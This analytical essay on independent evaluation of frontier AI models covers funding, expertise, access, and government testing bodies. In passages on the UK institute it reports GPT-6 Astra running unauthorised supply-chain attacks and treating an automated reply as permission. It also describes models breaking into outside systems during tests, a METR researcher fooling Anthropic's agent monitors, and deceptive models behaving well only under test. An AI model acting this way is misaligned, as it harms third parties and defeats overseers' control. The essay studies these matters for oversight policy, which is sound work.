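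Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for paying independent evaluators, and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is paying Accenture directly for now because it considers the work important and urgent. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* adds that Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators in the meantime, and that its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, emphasises that Anthropic itself described the arrangement as second best.

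These are good reasons for Anthropic to pay someone until a better system exists, but they don't explain why it chose a business partner. Anthropic does say that Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. That knowledge is useful, but some of it presumably comes from the same business that creates the conflict.

An evaluator can also have a financial interest in a developer that might buy it. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the owners of any evaluator that might receive such an offer have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The open letter's condition on ownership would apply only after a sale.

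### METR's donations and experts' shares

METR is funded by donations, so it does not depend on fees from developers. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it pays for its own work at Anthropic. However, developers have given it free access to models and compute credits to cover the cost of running them. This support is valuable because the models are expensive to test, and a developer could withdraw it. It gives developers less influence than fees would, because METR pays its staff with other money.

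Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's statement about its funding does not answer this, since it covers only companies and executives, not investors or ordinary employees. A donor who gives because they fear AI may also welcome alarming findings, while one who owns shares in a developer may not. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, philanthropic money is also too unpredictable, and too small in total, to support all the assessments that governments and the public want.

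Many of the people best able to judge frontier models have received shares in a developer as part of their pay. Anthropic favours banning assessors from holding shares in the company they evaluate. That would still allow someone with OpenAI shares to assess Anthropic, and a harsh verdict could raise the value of those shares. A ban on shares in any frontier developer would prevent this, but it would exclude more of a small group of experts. It would also need an exception for shares held through ordinary pension funds, many of which invest in Google and Meta.

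### Other ways to pay assessors

| Arrangement | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | To protect the fee from one developer | To please the developers that jointly finance the fund, or that still choose their assessors |
| Assignment by a third body | To win work by being lenient | To please whoever makes the assignments, or to protect other business with the developer |
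| Levy on developers | To soften a report so that developers keep contributing | To avoid findings that might lead the industry to lobby for a lower levy |
| Insurer payment | To hide dangers that could lead to large claims | To overlook harms that the policy does not cover |
| State payment | To please developers for money | To please a government that wants its AI industry to succeed |

The Tech Policy Press article proposes a common AI Assessment Fund, financed by the frontier companies. If five companies contributed equally to a voluntary fund, any one of them could cut its budget by 20% by leaving. A compulsory levy would prevent this, as does the fee that funds the American audit board. But a fund or a levy only changes where the money comes from. If developers could still choose their assessors, those known to be strict would get less work.

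Having a third body assign the evaluators deals with this directly. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the body would probably have to match them to developers by expertise instead of drawing lots. That would give it considerable power, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Publishing its reasons for each assignment would make favouritism easier to detect.

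According to an article in Fortune (2026), independent verification of AI will become a field of its own and eventually attract insurers. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a strong reason to want an accurate assessment, but its policies cap what it pays. In a hypothetical $50 billion disaster, an insurer with a $1 billion policy would cover only 2% of the cost. It might therefore examine common, moderate harms carefully and give little attention to the catastrophic ones that frontier frameworks are meant to prevent. It could also relax its requirements to win a developer's business.

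If the state pays assessors, they don't depend on developers' money, but a government can cut their budget after an unwelcome finding. A levy would come closest to the reforms that worked in Gujarat if an outside body also assigned the assessors and their work was regularly checked. It would still need separate rules on assessors owning shares in developers or doing other business with them.

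## The argument that only developers have the expertise and the compute

In Gujarat, an outsider with the right instrument could measure a chimney's smoke as well as the plant could. A frontier model is harder to measure. One argument for self-assessment is that nobody outside the developer can judge a model properly, whoever chooses and pays them. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

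1. Judging a frontier model takes detailed knowledge of how the developer trained it, how to draw out its abilities and how its safeguards might fail. Most people with this knowledge work for developers.
2. It also takes close access to the model and a lot of computing power, or compute, which developers have and outsiders lack.
3. Developers can't pass these things to outsiders in time for a release, without endangering their secrets, or at a reasonable cost.
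4. An assessor who lacks them will miss dangers that the developer's own staff would find.
5. Independent assessment would therefore be less reliable than self-assessment, even if developers are biased.

The conclusion can hold even if the bias is large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer finds the danger in 90 out of 100 unsafe models, but persuades itself to release half of those 90 anyway. It releases 55 unsafe models, the 10 it missed and the 45 it excused. An honest outsider who finds the danger in only 20 would let 80 through.

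### The 2024 exchange and the industry's position

People who make this argument usually don't conclude that assessment should be left to developers. In an online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic researcher said they knew of no third party that could carry out a strong audit of the company, so third-party audit seemed a "fabricated option", meaning one that people discuss as if it were available when it isn't. The researcher was still open to outside judgement, and pointed to Anthropic's support for new evaluators. A colleague, Sam Bowman, had described the need for widely respected organisations to provide such judgement as the most urgent safety issue that Anthropic couldn't address directly.

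METR conceded in its reply that it was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading developer. But it thought developers' willingness to share access and information was the greater constraint, especially on less laborious work, such as commenting on a test plan or placing an observer inside the company. Two years later, Anthropic gave METR employees desks and nearly the same access as its own staff. METR had grown by then, so the same arrangement might not have been possible in 2024, but Anthropic's decision suggests that the company's consent was a large part of what had been missing.

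The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, thinks third-party assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. It considers them most useful when a model is close to a danger threshold, when the safeguards are new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that outsiders have data or expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely.

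Under the Forum's approach, developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how much the assessor examines. This is awkward because an assessor would need to check the developer's judgements, including whether a model is close to a threshold.

### Where the expertise is

There are few outside evaluators. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, citing Business Insider, later put the number at around 35. METR struggled to hire enough researchers even while offering salaries of up to $503,000, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was talent, not money.

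METR's finances support her argument. In October 2024, the policy research organisation RAND (2024) announced that donors had committed about $38 million to a joint project with METR to evaluate frontier models. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is more than a third of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its evaluation work with Accenture. Smaller evaluators may be worse off. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", because evaluators need a workable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

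The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff. Its job notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes it as the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks. If that is right, no outside body has more than a small fraction of the developers' combined expertise.

But people take their expertise with them when they change jobs. Barnes worked at OpenAI for three years before leaving in 2022 to found METR, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. METR also employs former staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams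 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These people know how developers work, though their knowledge of any particular company goes out of date. Friendships and shareholdings from their old jobs can also threaten their independence.

Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, accepts part of the first premise. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider feasibly could. But Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues harmful goals while hiding its intentions or abilities. It argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building a model, and that developers have little commercial reason to acquire them. An outside group could gather the specialists and use them at several companies. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it plans to offer such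 assessments, but the difference in expertise it describes is plausible. An engineer who knows a model's training data thoroughly may know little about deception, biological weapons or how to judge a safety argument.

### What a demanding evaluation costs

Evaluations are expensive for charities but cheap compared with training a model. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, that uses 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their significance and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and a computer program checks its proofs. Testing GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000, and the model solved two problems.

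Epoch then gave the same model more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. The model solved five problems in all, and the total cost exceeded $220,000, more than a third of the $600,000 compute grant Epoch received in July 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR allowed up to $10,000 per run when it tested whether six models could speed up the training of a small language model.

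OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Epoch's $220,000 is about 0.2% of that. The second premise is therefore false if it means that an assessor needs as much compute as a developer.

A weaker version of the premise is more convincing, because a cheap test can make a model look less capable than it is. Epoch spent eleven times as much and found five solutions instead of two. If the question had been whether the model could help design a weapon, an evaluator who stopped at $20,000 might have wrongly cleared it. Results can also date quickly. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems.

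Good test material can cost as much as compute. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the rival bidders.

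Money doesn't fully solve the problem that models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the model's limits. One of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

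Developers also lack good tests. Anthropic admitted that its assessment of whether Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level AI research was more subjective than it would have liked. Cisco, which makes security models, told Axios that it had to build its own benchmark because the existing ones were no longer adequate. Poor tests are therefore a reason to distrust any confident conclusion, including the developer's.

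### Passing access to outsiders

Developers' choices create some of the obstacles outsiders face. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model before release, when they used to get weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

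A developer could reasonably reply that every extra week of testing delays a release. Apollo's answer is to assess the training run while it is happening. Outsiders would test intermediate versions of the model, examine the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. None of this would have to wait for the finished model, and it would also cover dangers that arise before release. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a capable model with harmful goals could already do damage during training or internal tests.

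Concerns about security are harder to dismiss. In one of the two incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August, attackers stole a key for running public models. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without its usual safeguards.

Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secret that an evaluator might leak. Training data is valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data can leave them. But an evaluator can remember a model's architecture or a training trick and repeat it in a few sentences. No computer system can prevent that, so developers must rely on confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict agreement.

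Working on the developer's machines creates a risk for the evaluator too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators need to keep some of their tests private. If a developer sees the questions, they could end up in its next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and a good score would then mean little. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards that would let outsiders examine a model's internal workings remotely while protecting both sides' data.

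Developers can also supply the compute, as they already do for METR. METR uses "significant free tokens" (units of text that developers normally charge for) in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt more than one assessment. METR could use donations to buy access to public models, but only the developer can supply an unreleased one. More funding for evaluators would therefore reduce this dependence but not end it. A guaranteed amount of compute, agreed before the evaluator reports any findings, would do more to protect its judgement.

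AI tools could reduce how much sensitive material outsiders need to see. In one Apollo proposal, an evaluator would write instructions for an AI model to search the training data for signs of scheming. The developer would run the search and return only the scores. Apollo admits that the evaluator would almost certainly need some raw data to get the instructions right. People would also have to check the results, because the AI agents that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack were often wrong and overconfident. A reviewing model from the developer under assessment might share the weaknesses of the model it was reviewing.

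### Secrecy and the knowledge gap

Apollo describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which developers won't give deep access to evaluators who lack expertise, and evaluators can't gain that expertise without access. If so, outsiders lack expertise partly because developers are secretive, and it is circular to use that lack as a reason to keep denying them access. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small portions of data, where a leak would do less harm.

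METR's November study of Anthropic is good evidence that access can matter more than skill. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. METR, which had deep access to the company, estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't just confirming their prior beliefs. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on that team, read the team's report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

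Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow progress. Other experts therefore can't fully check METR's reasoning, however skilled they are. Epoch makes a related complaint that the most impressive AI results in mathematics have come from companies that disclose little about how they got them.

Secrecy also protects the public. Detailed results from a weapons test could help someone build the weapon, and a full description of a safeguard could help an attacker get around it. Published training methods might help a less careful company build an equally capable model. These are strong reasons not to publish the evidence, but an assessor can examine it without publishing it. Apollo points out that financial auditors see information that could move share prices, and that chip factories handle designs from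 competing clients. These examples show that sharing secrets can work, although a small AI evaluator may not yet have the security of a large audit firm or chip maker.

### Repeating tests, designing tests and reviewing the evidence

How much expertise and compute an assessor needs depends on the task. The argument for self-assessment is strongest when the assessor has to repeat the developer's tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this can require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of time and compute. It may be impossible if the tests rely on secret techniques or on equipment that the developer can't share safely. Repeating the tests can reveal programming errors, or results that change with small differences in wording. But it also repeats any flaw in their design, so it gives outsiders the least independence even though it takes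 the most effort. The Forum says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They could also watch the developer's staff rerun those tests, which would need less access.

Designing new tests depends less on the developer's knowledge. The Forum says a representative version of the model and the existing documents may be enough, provided the assessor understands the danger and can draw out the model's abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As part of it, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered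 the notes and brainstorming. One skilled person with good access could therefore find important weaknesses without a developer's budget.

However, new tests are becoming harder to interpret. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Outsiders then need to examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and only the developer can give them that access.

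The argument is weakest when the task is to review the developer's evidence and reasoning, which doesn't take much compute. The Forum says reviewers need thorough documents, knowledge of the danger, experience with safety arguments and enough independence to challenge assumptions. Reviewers look for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or ignoring contrary results.

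METR, as an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey about the use of AI provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Finding these flaws took experience with surveys, which an outsider is as likely to have as an AI developer. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

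Assessors under IEC 61508 mostly do this third task, which is why one or two people can assess a process plant in several days. The project's engineers know the plant better than the assessor, but the standard doesn't let them make the final assessment. Aviation authorities likewise make the certification decision themselves, even though they delegate much of the work to manufacturers' staff.

Review also has limits. The Forum points out that documents describe how safeguards should work, and that a reviewer who runs no tests is unlikely to discover a new way around them. A reviewer may also be unable to detect a danger that the developer missed or hid. AI developers' tests are less mature than a pressure test on a valve, so reviewers of frontier models probably need to commission some new tests too.

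Even so, a reviewer could improve on both arrangements in the invented example. Suppose the developer's staff still run the tests and find the danger in 90 of the 100 unsafe models. A reviewer who reads their results stops 60% of the 45 models that the developer would have excused. Then 28 unsafe models are released, compared with 55 under self-assessment and 80 if the outsider worked alone. For this to work, the reviewer must see what the staff found and have the power to stop a release.

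## Whether government testing institutes supply independence

A government can pay experts to examine frontier models without taking a developer's money, and it can pass laws that let those experts see the evidence or stop a release. By December 2026, three public bodies were doing some of this work: the UK AI Security Institute, a US centre that until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union's AI Office. The British and American bodies test models before release but have no power to stop one. The AI Office has legal powers but may have to wait until a model is on the market to use them.

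### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 and runs it as a directorate of its science and technology department. The state pays its staff, who include more than 100 technical specialists. The institute describes its work as research on what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks.

The UK AI Security Institute can access unreleased models only with the developers' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could change this. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, the institute has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. CEPA's article is very favourable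 to the institute, and its author was a Google Public Policy Fellow.

In September 2026 Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September letter in which the institute said no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. But Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology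 must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The institute can't delay a release either. Narayan appealed to developers that month: "if you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the government's new plans contained no regulatory power and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

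### What the British tests have found

The institute influenced a release most clearly by testing safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. According to CEPA, OpenAI fixed all of them before the release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also credits joint testing with strengthening its protection against biological misuse.

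The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared safeguards across generations of models. The time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had increased about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. They could still get around every system's safeguards in some way, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a statement from DSIT, the institute's parent department.

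To measure hacking ability, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts. The Decoder reports that the model took over the whole network in three of them and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit might have produced a better result.

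*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts in May. It outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5-Cyber also took over the whole network in its best attempt. Ten attempts is a small sample, and even if the two versions of Mythos were equally capable, chance alone could produce a gap as large as three successes against six about a quarter of the time. The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The newer Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that no model had done so before.

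The institute published its April results after Anthropic had already decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. The tests therefore didn't cause that decision, but they gave the public evidence about the model from a source other than its developer.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur gives two reasons for caution in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The institute disclosed that a set-up error had started the models further inside the network than intended.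 A real attacker would also have to get past the developer's safeguards and any security staff watching the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless called the result a significant step up and urged organisations to reassess their defences. An outside test can therefore help potential victims even if it doesn't change the developer's decision.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

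Cyber ranges measure what a model can do when asked to attack. In September 2026 the institute published a study of unrequested attacks. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave the model a security task in a simulation, with OpenAI's protective cyber classifiers switched off. It recorded how often the model went beyond the task and carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

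Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that it faced a smaller set of tests. The institute then made the limits explicit by naming the local systems the model could work on and ruling out everything else. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes attacked other simulated targets. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

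The institute's main reservation was that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It concluded only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. OpenAI's usual safeguards are also meant to block such attacks, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the public version would carry them out.

OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra when the institute published these results. At about the same time, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model did not reliably stay within its authority. Eastern Eye attributes that decision to OpenAI's internal tests. The institute had found a related fault in the earlier model, but OpenAI alone decided how much that fault mattered for either release.

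### The US centre since June 2026

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. No statute had established the centre by June 2026, when a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to do so and to authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

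The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls it tiny and says staff have left. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

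Like the British institute, the centre gets access through voluntary agreements. In 2025, OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. The centre's staff later attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. They first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then devised an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI presents this as an example of outside testers helping it find and fix weaknesses.

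The government now does more of its testing in secret. CEPA reports that the government has had a classified process for measuring models since June 2026. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes other material, and in October it and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

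### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which funds it and employs its staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

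These powers are much stronger than those of the other two bodies, but few people are available to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

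Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office began by sending requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the models that pose the greatest risks. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support its testing. By October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. At that point it had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

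Those incidents also exposed a dispute over when the Office's powers begin. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers therefore think it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the European market. Even on this broader reading, the Office could not act on a dangerous model still in testing until it escaped.

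The Act doesn't require a developer to get the Office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The Office can intervene afterwards, but unlike an aviation authority, it doesn't make the developer wait until someone has judged the evidence.

### Testing without a safety verdict

| Question | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the assessor? | The British government | The US government | The European Commission |
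| Who sets the criteria? | The institute designs its tests, but no law sets a limit for release | The centre, sometimes with companies, but no law sets a limit for release | EU law sets the duties |
| What may the assessor see? | What developers agree to share, including unreleased models | What developers agree to share, including some unreleased products | Documents and models it can demand by law; its powers over models still in testing are disputed |
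| Who reaches the verdict? | The institute on its test results; the developer on safety | The centre on its test results; the developer on safety | The Commission on compliance with the Act |
| Can the verdict stop release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict a model, but release needs no prior approval |
| Who may publish it? | The institute, which has published unfavourable results | The centre, which has stopped publishing reports on particular systems | The Commission, subject to confidentiality |

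The strongest argument for calling these bodies independent is that no developer pays their staff or can dismiss them, which removes the main problem with the auditors in Gujarat. The British institute also has considerable technical independence, since it builds its own test ranges and did not help build the models it tests.

But neither the British nor the American body has full managerial independence, because the developer decides which models it may examine. The institute's staff know that a company could end their access after a harsh report. They published the Astra results, which suggests that this risk hasn't silenced them, though outsiders can't tell what they might have left unpublished.

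A more basic difficulty is that the British and American bodies mostly test models rather than assess whether they are safe enough. The institute reported how often GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets, but OpenAI judged whether its safeguards reduced that risk enough for release. The British science department said that the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was "not intended to make policy recommendations". In the Astra study, the institute wrote that fully assessing a model also requires finding new kinds of failure, which it called "an urgent and open technical question".

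The institute went further in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". An institute with this view could hardly certify the next generation of models as safe.

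Government tests have found faults and led OpenAI to correct some of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overlooks these tests when it says that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. It is more accurate about the final judgement, which developers in Britain and the United States still make themselves.

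### Borrowed criteria and classified knowledge

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that people in AI have confused "safety" with "alignment" and "capabilities", whereas safety engineers use the word for preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings. Their argument implies that a state institute that adopts the industry's capability tests also adopts the industry's idea of what matters, even if it is publicly funded and its staff have no obligations to the industry.

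The American centre gives this objection some support. Its partner Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026, with 600 questions on chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, and its head of policy argues that governments need their own tests for this reason. But a company with AI developers as customers still helped decide what the test measures.

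The objection is weaker against the British institute, which designs its own ranges and shares its testing software with other evaluators. But it also lacks a public criterion for deciding whether a result is acceptable. Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no British law or standard defines how many would be too many. By contrast, according to the Associated Press, the American car regulator's researchers crash cars into walls, publish the measurements and set national safety standards, so the manufacturer doesn't choose the standard its car must meet.

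Khlaaf and Myers West leave such criteria to elected representatives and regulators, so on their view the institute is right to only measure. Someone accountable to the public would then have to make the decision the developer makes now.

Defenders of state testing reply that the institutes have access to national security information that AI companies lack, as CEPA points out. A developer can test whether its model answers difficult questions about a pathogen, but a government may know from secret research or intelligence which steps have actually stopped people from making a weapon, and can test whether the model helps with those. This would give the government its own criterion, based on a real danger instead of a score on test questions.

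This is a good reason to have state testers for weapons and cyberattacks, even if developers have better AI engineers. It applies much less to testing whether a model will deceive its users or automate AI research, since governments have no long history of secret work on either. Classified tests are also hard for anyone else to check. If the US government cleared a model based on secret evidence, the public would have to trust the government's judgement as it now trusts the developer's.

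### Political pressure on state testers

A government testing institute can be independent of the developer and still depend on politicians who want a particular result. Under the accountants' ethics code, a threat of dismissal would count as intimidation whether it came from a client or a minister.

The American centre is the most exposed of the three to political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make the centre's findings more independent if the White House could decide which ones to publish. The Associated Press relied on anonymous sources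 and did not report that anyone had changed a finding.

The centre's parent agency, NIST, also promotes AI. In August 2026 it joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation (NIST, 2026). The White House told the Associated Press that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in the field. A report that a leading American model was unsafe would therefore be unwelcome to the government as well as to the model's developer.

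Britain has no leading developer of its own to protect, apart from Google DeepMind's large presence in London, so it has less reason to favour one company's model. It still wants AI to bring growth, as the institute's parent department says in its announcements. The government is also a customer of the industry it tests, because it has used frontier AI in two pilots that found more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own systems. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which may improve the research, but auditors would recognise it as a possible threat to independence through familiarity.

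Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers. The government has calculated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. Taking on this role could increase the number of competent evaluators, but it would also give the institute a stake in the success of companies whose work it might need to criticise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the institute's mandate would have to change.

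The institute's leaders are close to government too. In September 2026 its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gives ministers direct access to expert advice. It also means one person may help shape policy and later lead an institute whose findings bear on whether that policy is working.

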